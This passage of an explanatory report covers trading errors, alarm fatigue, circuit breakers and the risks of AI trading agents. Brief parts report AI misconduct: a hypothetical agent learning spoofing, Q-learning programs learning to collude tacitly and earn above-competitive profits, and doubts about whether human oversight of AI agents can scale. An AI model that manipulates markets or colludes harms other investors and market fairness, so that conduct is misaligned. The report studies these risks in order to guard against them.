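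An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. The regulators wrote only that the sales coincided with the fall, but they named no other cause in their notices. Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling early.

### Too many warnings

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond less to alarms after many have proved false or unimportant. The PRA found direct evidence of conditions that can cause it at Citigroup. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk closed a similar warning window and sent a basket with the wrong price limits. The trader indicated that the window appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. Three months earlier, internal auditors had reported that nobody in the European business checked whether traders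 were overriding soft blocks in that order system appropriately.

This doesn't prove that habit caused the 2022 override, since the trader also had a specific reason to believe the size was right. Knight wasn't a clear case of alarm fatigue either, because its staff had never treated the emails as alarms.

There is little research on traders themselves. Leaver and Reader (2016), in *Human Factors in Financial Trading*, classified the causes of 750 trading incidents. Slips or lapses played a part in 61% of them, poor awareness of the situation in 51% and problems with teamwork in 40%. Poor awareness and teamwork problems were the most common causes in the most serious incidents. Similarly, Citigroup's typing error became serious because two monitoring teams didn't understand what they were looking at. But a collection of incidents can't show how often traders ignore warnings, because it leaves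 out the occasions when a warning worked.

Alarms in industrial control rooms can also come too quickly for anyone to deal with one by one, as the 284 alerts at Citigroup did. Before an explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in about eleven minutes, according to Britain's Health and Safety Executive.

Medicine has better statistics on overrides. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed studies in which doctors overrode 49% to 96% of alerts, which resemble soft blocks. Many of those overrides were probably correct, because an alert may concern a risk the doctor has already considered. The same is likely in trading, where most alarms for rare events are false. A high override rate shows that a warning seldom changes what traders do, but it doesn't show that they are careless.

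### Trusting the system too much

People also miss faults because they trust an automatic system to catch them. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed research on this, much of it from aviation and laboratory simulations. People were most likely to overlook a failure of automation when other tasks competed for their attention. This happened to both experts and beginners, and practice alone did not prevent it. The finding suggests that Citigroup's covering desk, which was busy with clients' questions, would have had difficulty monitoring a second set of orders.

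The trader's reliance on a single field is a simpler kind of over-trust. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a standards body run by market firms, describes a similar risk. In one scenario, an AI system summarises a client's emails, calls and past trades and recommends a price, and the trader may come to accept the summary without applying judgement. FMSB adds that traders can also rely too heavily on aids that don't use AI.

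An AI summary of the 711 warnings could have helped if it had begun with the size of the basket. A summary stating that most of the warnings concerned large orders and missing data would have been accurate, but it might have made the override feel even safer.

Automation may also erode the skills people need when it fails. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that operators in industrial control who rarely take over get little practice, yet have to take over in the most difficult situations. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014) reports simulator tests of airline pilots. Their hand-flying skills had mostly survived, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position and working out what to do next without the usual automation.

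The parallel is plausible, because a trader taking over a half-finished hedge also needs to know the current position and the next step. But the regulators attributed the failures at Knight and Citigroup to missing controls and poor procedures, not to lost skill. Citigroup's covering desk didn't ordinarily monitor suspensions of orders from the bank's own trading desks, so its problem is better described as unfamiliarity.

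### Price moves too fast for people

In *Abrupt Rise of New Machine Ecology Beyond Human Response Time*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) counted very fast price jumps in US shares. They defined a jump as a price moving at least ten times in a row in the same direction, by more than 0.8% in total, in less than 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 between January 2006 and February 2011, about 14 per trading day across the market. For comparison, they noted that a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate.

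They argued that below roughly this duration, the market enters an all-machine phase in which crowds of algorithms with similar strategies cause sudden price jumps. In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), Golub, Keane and Poon studied the four most volatile months of 2006 to 2011 and instead attributed the jumps mainly to intermarket sweep orders, which let a trader take offers at several price levels on one exchange without waiting for better prices elsewhere. If the order book is thin, one such order can change the price ten times in a few milliseconds, even if no other algorithm reacts.

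To prevent the jumps, supervisors should worry about how similar the algorithms are if Johnson and colleagues are right, or about order types and the fragmentation of trading across exchanges if Golub and colleagues are. Counting the jumps can't show which explanation is right, because both mechanisms can produce the same sequence of prices. Data from four unusually volatile months also can't show what caused every jump in five years.

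Under either explanation, nobody could have intervened during the jumps. But staff had 45 minutes to act at Knight and 14 at Citigroup, so slow reflexes don't explain those cases. Staff at both firms didn't correctly understand what was happening, and those at Knight also had no rule for when to stop.

### What people add, and whether review can scale

The best argument for human judgement is that a person may know what an order was for. Citigroup's trader recognised the error by comparing the position on the screen with the one the client's trade should have produced. An automatic control could make the same comparison only if someone had entered the intended position correctly, and here the entry was wrong.

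People can refrain from trading for reasons an algorithm has not learned. FMSB describes a hypothetical market-making agent that treats the effect of its own trades as a market signal and trades faster. Another might learn to place large orders and quickly cancel them because this improves its results, without having learned that this is spoofing. A person who understood the cause could stop either agent, but would first have to notice the behaviour. FMSB therefore recommends automatic controls outside the AI system that can detect prohibited patterns.

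Responsibility is a separate argument for human oversight. FMSB wants each trading agent to have one named person who owns the code and another who oversees its use. The FCA's director of market oversight similarly called human expertise and judgement essential in *Composing the future* (Holland, 2025). Neither argument requires a person to approve every action. A manager can be responsible for an algorithm's limits just as an engineer can be responsible for a bridge without inspecting every car that crosses it.

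Firms increasingly doubt that people can review AI systems one decision at a time. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records discussions with banks and insurers in late 2025. Several participants said their usual way of validating models, which depends on understanding how inputs lead to outputs, would not be sustainable in its current form as AI agents spread. The summary notes that such agents challenge the idea of a human in the loop. Several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes.

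The Bank of England runs a consortium of AI specialists from finance, technology and universities. At its meeting in February 2026, members thought that keeping a human in the loop might become "increasingly strained" as firms moved AI agents from back offices into markets, according to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). They also warned that agents could leave less time to escalate a problem or use a kill switch. In a speech quoted in Banking Exchange's *Bank of England warns AI agents could need new rules*, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, called reliance on a human in the loop for all agent actions "unlikely to be realistic".

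Suppose an agent takes 5,000 actions a day, one of them seriously wrong, and reviewers spend 30 seconds on each. The review takes about 42 hours, so the firm needs at least five people working full days. Each reviewer sees a bad action about once every five days and approves thousands of good ones in between, which makes alarm fatigue very likely.

The views reported to the Bank are opinions, and the published records contain no measurements of error rates or workload. Firms also have an interest in cheaper review, and most of the discussion concerned finance in general rather than trading. FMSB, which spoke to trading practitioners, reported in the same month that market-facing AI still operated under human supervision and that firms were not known to use generative AI to trade directly. This is only partly reassuring, because Citigroup's orders were also under human supervision.

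FMSB favours monitoring a system's outputs, because the inner workings of complex models are becoming too hard to interpret. But one consortium member thought that errors might become so hard to detect that firms would need to monitor individual components in real time. At Knight, the outputs were enough to show that something was badly wrong, but staff needed information about individual servers to find the cause.

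### Tasks that suit people

People do best at tasks that allow time to think and require knowledge of a trade's purpose. Setting limits is one of them, provided someone else checks the work. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders in another part of Citigroup didn't know they needed approval to change a limit on the size of automatic price quotes, and made about 985 changes without it. Of these, 31 raised the limit. The threshold that staff raised during the pandemic shows that an emergency setting can become permanent because nobody remembers to change it back. If such settings expired automatically, someone would have to justify renewing them.

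People are poorly suited to stopping a fault they have to spot among hundreds of alerts. Citigroup's staff failed to respond to alerts about suspended orders and about orders that were still trading. Only the second failure did much harm, because the active orders kept selling until someone stopped them, while the suspended ones could not trade unless someone released them. When a firm can choose, requiring human action to continue trading is usually safer than requiring it to stop trading, although an automatic stop can leave a hedge half finished.

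Automatic stops can fail as well. In May 2021, a software fault at Citigroup disabled both the control that should have caught duplicate orders and its notifications. The bank sent an exchange about 600 orders a second for a single share. The exchange noticed at 14:27, and Citigroup's staff had stopped the orders by 14:45, after the bank had sent more than a million. Staff therefore need the authority and means to stop trading themselves when something looks wrong.

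People are better suited to deciding when to restart trading than when to halt it, because after a halt the faulty orders have stopped and staff can test their explanation of the fault before acting on it. They may still be under pressure, since the firm can lose money on unhedged positions while it waits, so the person who approves the restart should not be someone whose profits depend on it.

Human judgement also helps in investigating faults, but only if staff look beyond the immediate problem. In October 2011, ten months before its collapse, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate live quotes. Knight changed that system and added a check of the test data to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could send faulty orders.

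## Trading halts and price limits

At Knight and Citigroup, faulty orders kept executing while staff tried to understand them. An exchange can give people more time by halting everyone's trading for a while. Without trades, prices stop changing, so no further stop-loss orders trigger, and an execution algorithm that tracks volume has no new volume to respond to. A person who needs five minutes to read the news, check a position and get permission to buy can then take part on the same terms as a program that needs a few microseconds.

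A halt interrupts the rounds of selling that produce the multiplier and gives buyers time to arrive before the next round. This helps if the fall comes mostly from feedback. If investors have learned that shares are worth 10% less, a halt only delays the fall and prevents people who need to sell from doing so. The exchange has to stop trading before anyone knows what is causing the fall, so it relies on thresholds set in advance.

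### Market-wide circuit breakers

A market-wide circuit breaker compares a share index with the previous day's close. The table compares the US rule, which uses the S&P 500, with the South Korean rule and one that China tried in January 2016.

| Market | First threshold | Second threshold | Third threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7%: 15 minutes | 13%: 15 minutes | 20%: rest of the day |
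| South Korea | 8%: 20 minutes | 15%: 20 minutes | 20%: rest of the day |
| China, 2016 | 5%: 15 minutes | 7%: rest of the day | None |

From 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the close, only the 20% threshold stops trading in the US. The 7% threshold halted the market on four days in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread.

A market-wide circuit breaker does not stop trading in a single share that collapses unless the index also falls sharply. When Accenture traded at one cent on 6 May 2010, the market as a whole had not fallen far enough to trigger the circuit breaker then in force.

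### One share under limit-up limit-down

The US rule for single shares, limit-up limit-down, began as a pilot in 2012 and became permanent in 2019, according to LULD Plan, the website of the exchanges and the industry regulator that run it. It confines trading to a band around a reference price, which is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes:

price band = reference price ± (percentage × reference price).

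For shares above $3, the price band is 5% for large companies and 10% for most others. The bands for large companies double in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

Suppose a large company's share has a reference price of $25.00, so its band runs from $23.75 to $26.25. An investor sends a big sell order, which uses up every bid down to $23.75. Nobody may trade below that price, so the unsold shares wait there as an offer. The lowest offer now equals the bottom of the band, which starts a "limit state" of up to 15 seconds. If buyers take all the shares offered at $23.75, or the seller cancels, trading continues. If any remain after 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause, and every other US exchange must stop trading it too.

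Most limit states end without a pause. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses, so about eight in nine limit states ended within the 15 seconds. There were 43 pauses on an average trading day, up 22.5% from 2024. About two thirds of pauses were in shares of smaller companies priced at $3 or more. The committee saw no need to recalibrate the bands, but it based this mainly on how often halts occurred, which doesn't show whether they gave investors better prices.

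The rule can miss a steady fall because the reference price falls too. If a share loses 1.5% a minute and trades arrive evenly, the five-minute average is only about 4% above the current price. The exchanges leave the reference price unchanged until the average has moved by at least 1%, which can widen the gap to nearly 5%. The share could lose 14% in ten minutes without reaching its band. If trading speeds up during the fall, recent trades count for more in the average and the reference price follows the market more closely. Knight's runaway orders moved some prices by more than 10%, but a 10% move spread over 45 minutes is only about 0.2% a minute.

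### Reopening by auction

After a pause, the listing exchange collects orders and looks for the single price at which the most shares can trade. In this invented example, the share described above reopens after its five-minute pause.

| Price | Shares buyers want at this price | Shares sellers offer at this price | Shares that could trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $24.00 | 4,000 | 30,000 | 4,000 |
| $23.50 | 12,000 | 26,000 | 12,000 |
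| $23.00 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| $22.50 | 31,000 | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| $22.00 | 40,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |

All 20,000 shares trade at the auction price of $23.00. In continuous trading, a seller in a hurry would have sold at lower and lower prices and triggered other programs. The auction price also becomes the new reference price, so trading resumes with a band from $21.85 to $24.15.

The exchange accepts the auction price only if it falls within a price range called a collar. For example, the collar's lower limit might be 5% below $23.75, or about $22.56. If the orders balanced only at $22.00, the exchange would extend the pause and widen the collar. NYSE's *ETF Fact Sheet Amendment 12* describes extensions of up to five minutes, with a wider collar each time.

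Other exchanges could once resume trading in a halted share after ten minutes, even if the listing exchange had not reopened it. An SEC order in the Federal Register (2017) ended this, and they must now wait for the listing exchange's reopening auction. The change should make a second halt less likely, because trading restarts from a price that buyers and sellers have already agreed on.

During a pause, staff at a trading firm need to find out whether there is news, whether their own algorithms contributed to the fall, and whether their hedges in other markets are still in place. They then decide which waiting orders to cancel, whether to bid in the auction and which programs to restart. Five minutes is enough to check the news and a position, but rarely enough to diagnose a software fault like Knight's. A firm that still doesn't know the cause when the pause ends will sensibly keep its programs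 off, but if many firms do so, the auction will have few bids.

Fixed rules set the timing and collars, so exchange staff have less discretion. One exception is the "straddle state", in which the best bid is below the band but the best offer is inside it. Nobody can sell to that bid, but the share has not met the condition for an automatic pause, so the listing exchange may declare one if trading looks abnormal. Straddle states occurred more than a million times in 2025, too often for anyone to consider each one.

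### Volatility interruptions in Europe

European exchanges usually respond to a sharp move in a share's price with a volatility interruption, which switches the share from continuous trading to an auction. Many identify sharp moves using two price ranges, a dynamic one around the last trade and a static one around the latest auction price.

Suppose a share opened at €26.00 in the morning auction and last traded at €25.00. The dynamic range is 3% from the last trade and the static range is 8% from the auction price, so the lower limits are €24.25 and €23.92. An order that would trade at €24.20 breaches the dynamic limit, so the exchange starts an auction before the trade takes place. The static range is needed for gradual falls, because the dynamic limit moves down with each trade. If each trade is 1% below the one before, the fifth would be at €23.77, which breaches the static limit.

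An interruption typically lasts a few minutes and ends at a random moment, so traders can't time a last-second order to shift the auction price. Exchanges set their own price ranges and don't automatically copy each other's interruptions, so a share can be in an auction on one exchange while it trades normally on another.

EU legislators changed the law in 2024 and told ESMA to write a standard on circuit breakers, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA final report on SI notification, the volume cap and transparency calculations* (2025). ESMA published its draft, RTS 7a, on 10 April 2025. The draft would require every trading venue to have trading halts, price collars or similar mechanisms, as the law firm CMS explains in *ESMA's Final Reports on Order Execution Policies, New SI ITS*. The draft takes effect only once the European Commission adopts it. Each exchange could choose the mechanisms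 that suit its market, but exchanges may then respond differently to the same fall in prices.

### 24 August 2015: funds without reliable prices

The first severe test of the US rules came on Monday, 24 August 2015, after sharp falls in Asian markets. SEC staff reconstructed the morning in a research note, and Hedge Fund Alpha republished the note's summary as *Equity Market Volatility*. E-mini futures had fallen 5%, the most allowed before the stock market opened, and the futures exchange paused trading in them from 9:25 to 9:30. Traders lost one of their main guides to share prices for the last five minutes before the opening.

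The New York Stock Exchange then opened many shares late, because people took part in setting opening prices on volatile days. By 9:35, it had opened trading in only 38% of the S&P 500 companies it listed. Other exchanges traded the unopened shares in the meantime, but with little depth.

This was a serious problem for exchange-traded funds, because arbitrage between a fund and its holdings requires reliable prices for the holdings and a way to trade them. If shares that make up 40% of a fund have not opened and might be anywhere from 0 to 15% lower, the value of the whole fund is uncertain by 6%. A cautious market maker will then bid near the bottom of that range or not at all.

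In the opening minutes, the quantity on offer in exchange-traded products was more than 90% lower than usual. Their prices fell through their bands, and exchanges halted them repeatedly. Of 1,278 halts that day, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Each halt also left traders in similar funds without a price and a possible hedge.

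The late openings can't be the whole explanation. A large fund that follows the Nasdaq 100 index also swung wildly, although all Nasdaq-listed shares had opened on time. About 80% of exchange-traded products had no halt. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, compared 926 funds. Those with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as those with the smallest, and those with the largest losses of order-book depth were five times as likely as those with the smallest. The strongest predictor was how closely a fund normally followed the S&P 500, perhaps because investors who wanted a quick exit from the US share market sold those funds first. The study did not test whether one halt caused another.

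The market-wide circuit breaker never triggered because the official S&P 500 fell only 5.2%, short of the 7% threshold. The index still used Friday's closing prices for shares that had not yet opened in New York. At live trade prices, the shares held by the largest S&P 500 fund were down 8%. The late openings, meant to calm trading in individual shares, had therefore distorted the index used to determine whether to halt the whole market.

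### Sterling, 7 October 2016: one market stops and another doesn't

Currencies trade on many platforms that have no shared circuit breaker. Shortly after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, the pound fell by about 9% against the dollar and recovered most of the loss within minutes. The BIS report *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017) describes the fall second by second.

| London time | Event |
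|---|---|
| 00:07:03 | The pound trades at $1.26 and heavy selling begins |
| 00:07:15 | The pound reaches $1.24, and the Chicago futures exchange pauses sterling futures for 10 seconds |
| 00:07:29 | Futures reach their daily limit and can't trade below it |
| 00:07:41 | The pound trades at $1.1491 on the Reuters platform |
| 00:09:29 | The futures exchange halts trading for two minutes |
| 00:11:29 | Futures reopen with a lower limit |

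Over more than four minutes from the start of the first pause, futures prices could move freely for only about four seconds. Some market makers in the cash market used futures prices to set their own quotes and traded futures to hedge. Without freely moving futures prices, they had reason to widen their spreads or stop quoting, while the pound kept falling on platforms that had no halt.

More than four fifths of the fall came after the futures pause, but this does not prove that the pause caused it. Banks that had sold currency options needed to sell more pounds as the price fell. In data from twelve of these banks, potential selling was heaviest at around $1.24, the price at which the futures stopped. The BIS group considered it impossible to separate the effect of the pause from that of the large price moves just before it. Bank Underground's *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (2018), a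 post by Bank of England staff, also leaves open how much weight each explanation deserves. The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that a halt in one market can leave traders in a connected market with less information just when they need it.

Trading firms took much longer to resume trading than the futures exchange did, with their own protective halts lasting between two and 30 minutes. Some programs restarted automatically, but many needed a manager's approval. The staff on duty in Asia were often less able to make use of a pause because they had less experience with sterling and lower risk limits than their colleagues in London.

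### 10 October 2025: automatic liquidation with no common halt

Cryptocurrency exchanges let customers trade with a lot of borrowed money and automatically close their positions when losses grow too large. Suppose three traders each hold $10,000 of a coin, and the exchange closes a position once the trader's own money falls below 2% of the position's value. The trader who put in $500 loses the position after the price falls about 3%, the one who put in $1,000 after about 8%, and the one who put in $2,000 after about 18%. When the exchange sells the first trader's coins, the price moves towards the second trader's threshold. Stop-loss orders form a similar chain, but in these forced sales the exchange places the orders and customers can't cancel them.

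Exchanges closed more than $19 billion of positions this way in the crash of 10 October 2025. Some also used "auto-deleveraging". When a losing trader's money and the exchange's reserve can't cover the loss, the exchange closes the positions of winning traders on the other side. This keeps the exchange solvent but, like a kill switch, it can leave a trader with only one side of a hedge, for example when a fund loses the futures that protected its coins.

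A poor reference price made matters worse on Binance, the largest exchange. USDe, a token designed to be worth a dollar, fell to about 65 cents there but stayed much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Customers who had used USDe as collateral lost positions because Binance valued it at the price in its own order book. Binance later paid affected customers about $283 million.

An exchange that halted alone would have gained little. Its customers could not have closed their positions while the price kept falling elsewhere, and it would have had more positions to liquidate when it reopened. A common halt would have required agreement between competing exchanges in many countries, and it could not have stopped lending and trading programs that run on public blockchains without an operator. Nobody can say how much a common halt would have reduced the fall. Even without a common halt, exchanges could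 reduce the risk by liquidating positions in smaller steps and valuing collateral at an average price from several markets.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on Monday 4 January 2016, the first trading day of the year. The index fell 5% that afternoon, and trading stopped for 15 minutes. Soon after trading resumed, the fall reached 7% and the market closed for the day. On Thursday, the same sequence closed the market within half an hour of the opening. The authorities suspended the rule that evening, after it had closed the market early on two of the four days it was in use.

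The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so anyone who still held shares after the first halt had good reason to fear that the market would soon close for the day. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts delayed the adjustment of prices and increased volatility and speculation. But investors had other reasons to sell that week. The yuan was weakening, and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The rule probably sped up a fall that had already begun for other reasons.

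### Does an approaching halt speed up selling?

Economists call the pull of an approaching limit the magnet effect. Suppose an investor must raise cash by the end of the day. Selling immediately in a weak market would cost her an extra $10,000, while being trapped by a halt would cost $50,000. Her expected cost is lower if she sells at once whenever the chance of a halt is above 20%. Each investor who sells for this reason pushes the index closer to the threshold, which makes a halt more likely for everyone else.

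*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) builds this idea into a model of a whole market. Optimistic investors borrow to buy shares from pessimistic ones. A borrower can normally limit losses by selling as prices fall, but not during a halt. Optimists therefore sell shares to repay their loans before a halt, and pessimists will buy those shares only at a lower price. As the index nears the threshold, volatility and trading rise sharply, which makes a halt more likely.

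In the model, whether circuit breakers are harmful depends on why people trade, according to an earlier abstract of the paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are "circuit breakers" overrated?* (2023). A halt prevents useful trades if people trade mainly to share risk, but it can protect them from bad trades if they are speculating irrationally.

Chen and colleagues report that market data support their predictions. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) also found a strong pull towards upper price limits, in shares that hit them during a market collapse. By one measure, this pull was six times as strong when the index was within three percentage points of a market-wide halt. The sample was small, and because the shares were rising, the result is only indirect evidence about panic selling.

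Market-wide halts are rare. For *The magnet effect of price limits*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected cases from six countries in March 2020 and still had only nine to study. A more basic difficulty is that a fall has to continue to reach a threshold, so if researchers look only at days with a halt, prices will seem to rush towards the limit even if no trader has thought about the limit. A fairer comparison includes days when the index came close and turned back, or a market that trades the same asset without the limit.

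Studies with better comparisons have not always found the magnet effect. Berkman and Steenbeek compared Nikkei futures in Osaka, where price limits were strict, with those in Singapore, where they were looser. In 1998, they reported that trading moved to Singapore as prices neared the Osaka limit, but found no sign that the limit attracted prices. In 2007, Abad and Pascual also reported no magnet effect on Spain's exchange, where reaching a limit leads to a short auction.

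These findings are compatible with the theory, because the traders could still exit their positions in another market or in an auction a few minutes later. The magnet effect should be strongest when a halt is long and covers every market, as China's was. On present evidence, it is a plausible danger of badly designed halts but not a general reason to avoid halts.

### Coordination and calibration

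The BIS group noted that halts in only some markets may have worsened both August 2015 and the fall in sterling. One answer is to coordinate halts across shares, funds, futures and options, as Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015) argued in *US Equity Market Structure*. They worked for BlackRock, the largest provider of exchange-traded funds, which had a commercial interest in preventing a repeat of August 2015, but the fund data support their argument.

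When every connected market halts together, nobody has to quote without a reference price, but investors can't hedge or raise cash. This gives them a stronger reason to sell before the halt. A coordinated halt therefore needs to be short and unlikely to recur straight away, with an auction at a known time.

Thresholds should also reflect how much a market normally moves. A 5% fall is extraordinary for an index that typically moves 1% a day, but it is only twice the usual move for one that typically moves 2.5%, so a 5% threshold will halt trading in the second index often. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes halting trading when volatility, rather than the price, reaches a set level. In its model, this weakens the magnet effect, though the paper calls the proposal a first step.

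South Korea's fixed threshold triggered repeated trading halts in 2026. The halt on 7 July was the sixth of the year for the country's main index, the Kospi, and the twelfth in the exchange's history, according to India Infoline's *Kospi Plunges Over 8%, Triggers Circuit Breaker* (2026). The eighth of the year came on 29 July, when investors sold semiconductor shares over doubts about spending on artificial intelligence, as The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reports.

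The Kospi fell more than 8% again on 15 October. UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%* (2026), which relays another outlet's report, describes a 20-minute halt during which traders could cancel orders but not enter new ones, followed by a ten-minute auction. The index closed 7.57% down, slightly above the level at which trading had stopped. The halt may have steadied the market, or the selling may already have been nearly over. In an MIT Sloan article, Chen similarly questioned whether the frequent US halts of March 2020 were necessary during a major fundamental shock.

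Some exchanges restrict only automated orders. South Korea's "sidecar" suspends program selling for five minutes when index futures fall too far. On 7 July, it took effect at 10:23 a.m., but the index still reached the 8% threshold at 1:51 p.m. On 4 March 2026, Thailand's exchange halted trading shortly before the lunch break after an 8.01% fall. It asked its members to keep program trading off from the restart until the close (MGR Online, 2026). Such restrictions can break a feedback loop between selling programs, but if they also cover market makers' and arbitrageurs' programs, they remove bids that people may be too slow to replace.

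US exchanges are preparing for overnight trading, when few people are at their desks. Under the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), new price bands should apply between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. starting on 6 December 2026. The bands use two reference prices, the day's close and the last trade as of 7:45 p.m., and run from 20% below the lower price to 20% above the higher one. If a share closed at $25 and last traded at $24, it could move between $19.20 and $30 overnight. When a share reaches a band, staff at the listing exchange will decide whether to halt it, as trading won't stop automatically. A halted share can't reopen until the overnight session ends.

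## Correlated and collusive behaviour among AI traders

Market-wide circuit breakers do not protect a group of traders who suffer heavy losses while the share index barely moves. In the week of 6 August 2007, many quantitative hedge funds, which pick shares with statistical models, lost heavily within about three days, yet the S&P 500 ended the week slightly higher. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (Meng and Chen, 2026) cites the economists Khandani and Lo, who traced the losses to funds cutting similar positions at the same time.

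Such a fund typically buys shares that its model rates as cheap and sells short those it rates as expensive, meaning it sells borrowed shares that it must buy back later. Suppose two funds with similar models both own share X and have sold share Y short. The first fund needs cash, so it sells X and buys back Y. X falls, Y rises, and the second fund loses on both. If its lender or its own risk rules then force it to shrink, it makes the same two trades and causes similar losses at a third fund. This is the same multiplier, working through a particular set of shares instead of the whole market.

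Without access to the funds' accounts, Khandani and Lo simulated a simple trading strategy on past prices and inferred from its losses that someone had sold one or more large portfolios in a hurry. Prices rebounded on 10 August, which fits forced selling better than bad news about the companies. The funds did not need to communicate for this to happen, and each fund's managers could have thought it well diversified because it held shares in hundreds of companies.

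### Counting independent traders

A group of traders who often buy and sell together behaves like a smaller group. Suppose there are N traders whose net orders have the same standard deviation σ, and the average correlation between two traders' orders is ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always match). The variance of their combined order is

Nσ² × [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

Their average order therefore varies as much as the average order of this many independent traders:

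effective number = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

The table applies this to 100 traders who each have a typical net order of 1,000 shares.

| Average correlation ρ | Effective number of traders | Typical net order of the group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.05 | 17 | 24,000 |
| 0.45 | 2.2 | 67,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 100,000 |

A correlation of 0.05 would be hard to notice in the records of any two firms, but it more than doubles the imbalance that other traders have to absorb. Adding more traders hardly helps, because at this correlation the effective number of independent traders can't exceed 20.

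The formula also shows why a shared supplier matters. If 30 of the 100 firms rent the same model and trade identically while the other 70 trade independently, the average correlation is only about 0.09. But the effective number is about 10, even though the firms make 71 separate decisions, because the block of 30 dominates the total.

An average over calm months can badly understate the correlation in a week like that of August 2007. The formula also describes only one group of traders, such as quantitative funds. It can't be applied to a whole market, because every purchase is someone else's sale and all net orders add up to zero. The harm the group can do depends on how much everyone else can buy.

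### An assumed correlation

Meng and Chen put a number on the similarity of AI systems. In their model, investment firms use AI to find the same predictable price patterns, and their systems share some errors because they learn from similar data. The more firms trade on a pattern, the faster its profits disappear. The time it takes for half of the profit to go is

h = ln 2 / (θ + δ),

where θ is the natural rate of decay and δ is the extra decay from AI trading. With θ at 0.012 a month and no AI, h is about 58 months. Meng and Chen assume that 70% of institutions use AI and set the similarity of their systems at 0.6, which brings h down to 18 months. AI trading would then account for more than two thirds of the decay.

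The 0.6 is an input to the model, so it is not evidence of how alike real traders are. Meng and Chen also report that institutions' portfolios became 42% more similar between 2013 and 2024, but they simulated these portfolios, calibrating them to patterns in US regulatory filings. They also simulated the hedge fund returns and the 2010 flash crash. A simulation can show the effects of similarity, but finding out how similar traders were on 6 May 2010 would require account records like those Kirilenko and colleagues used. In those records, large sellers, fast intermediaries and probable arbitrageurs behaved quite differently, which does not fit Meng and Chen's description of homogeneous systems executing similar strategies.

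Their 0.6 shouldn't be used in the effective-number formula either. In their equations it multiplies the shared error, so if shared and private errors are equally large, the correlation between two systems' errors is 0.6², or 0.36. The systems' complete signals are more correlated, because both also contain the true pattern. The correlation between their trades could be different again, since firms may act on similar forecasts at different times and in different sizes.

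The model predicts that the returns of funds using AI will grow more alike as more funds adopt it, and this could be tested with real data.

### Trading less to earn more

The funds lost money in 2007 because they traded alike. Traders can also profit from acting alike if they all limit their trading. In an invented example, two traders know that a share is worth 12 cents more than its current price. Each 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by 1 cent, and both pay the final price.

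| What they do | First trader buys | Second trader buys | Price rise | First trader's profit | Second trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3,000 | 3,000 | 6 cents | $180 | $180 |
| Both compete | 4,000 | 4,000 | 8 cents | $160 | $160 |
| Only the first competes | 4,500 | 3,000 | 7.5 cents | $202.50 | $135 |

Both traders earn more if they both buy less. The price then moves only half the way to the true value, instead of two thirds, so it is less accurate and the people who sell to them get less for their shares. But either trader can earn an extra $22.50 by buying more while the other keeps to this arrangement. If the traders meet only once, the arrangement fails. If they meet repeatedly, a trader who breaks it gains $22.50 once, then earns $20 less in every later round in which the other competes too.

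People usually have to talk to each other to sustain collusion. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether trading programs would come to collude by themselves. They extended Kyle's 1985 model to several informed traders who trade repeatedly. The other participants are noise traders, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, investors who ignore news and buy more when the price is low, and a market maker. The market maker sets prices to balance the cost of pricing the asset wrongly against the cost of holding a large inventory.

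The informed traders are Q-learning programs, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table with the estimated value, Q, of every order size in every situation. In the July 2025 version of the paper, a situation consists of the last price, the last true value and the current true value. After each trade the program updates one entry:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + discounted value of the next situation).

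The learning rate α determines how much the latest result counts. A program usually picks the order with the highest Q but sometimes picks one at random, and these random picks become less frequent as training goes on. It has no information about the other programs' orders or whom it is trading against.

The programs earned profits above the competitive level "without agreement, communication, or intent", as Dou and colleagues put it. This happened in two ways, depending on the market.

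### Collusion through prices

In a market with little noise trading and many investors who ignore news, the programs learned to watch the price. In the invented example, competing alone raises the price by 7.5 cents instead of 6. The other trader can detect that difference if noise traders usually move the price by a tenth of a cent, but not if they usually move it by 10 cents.

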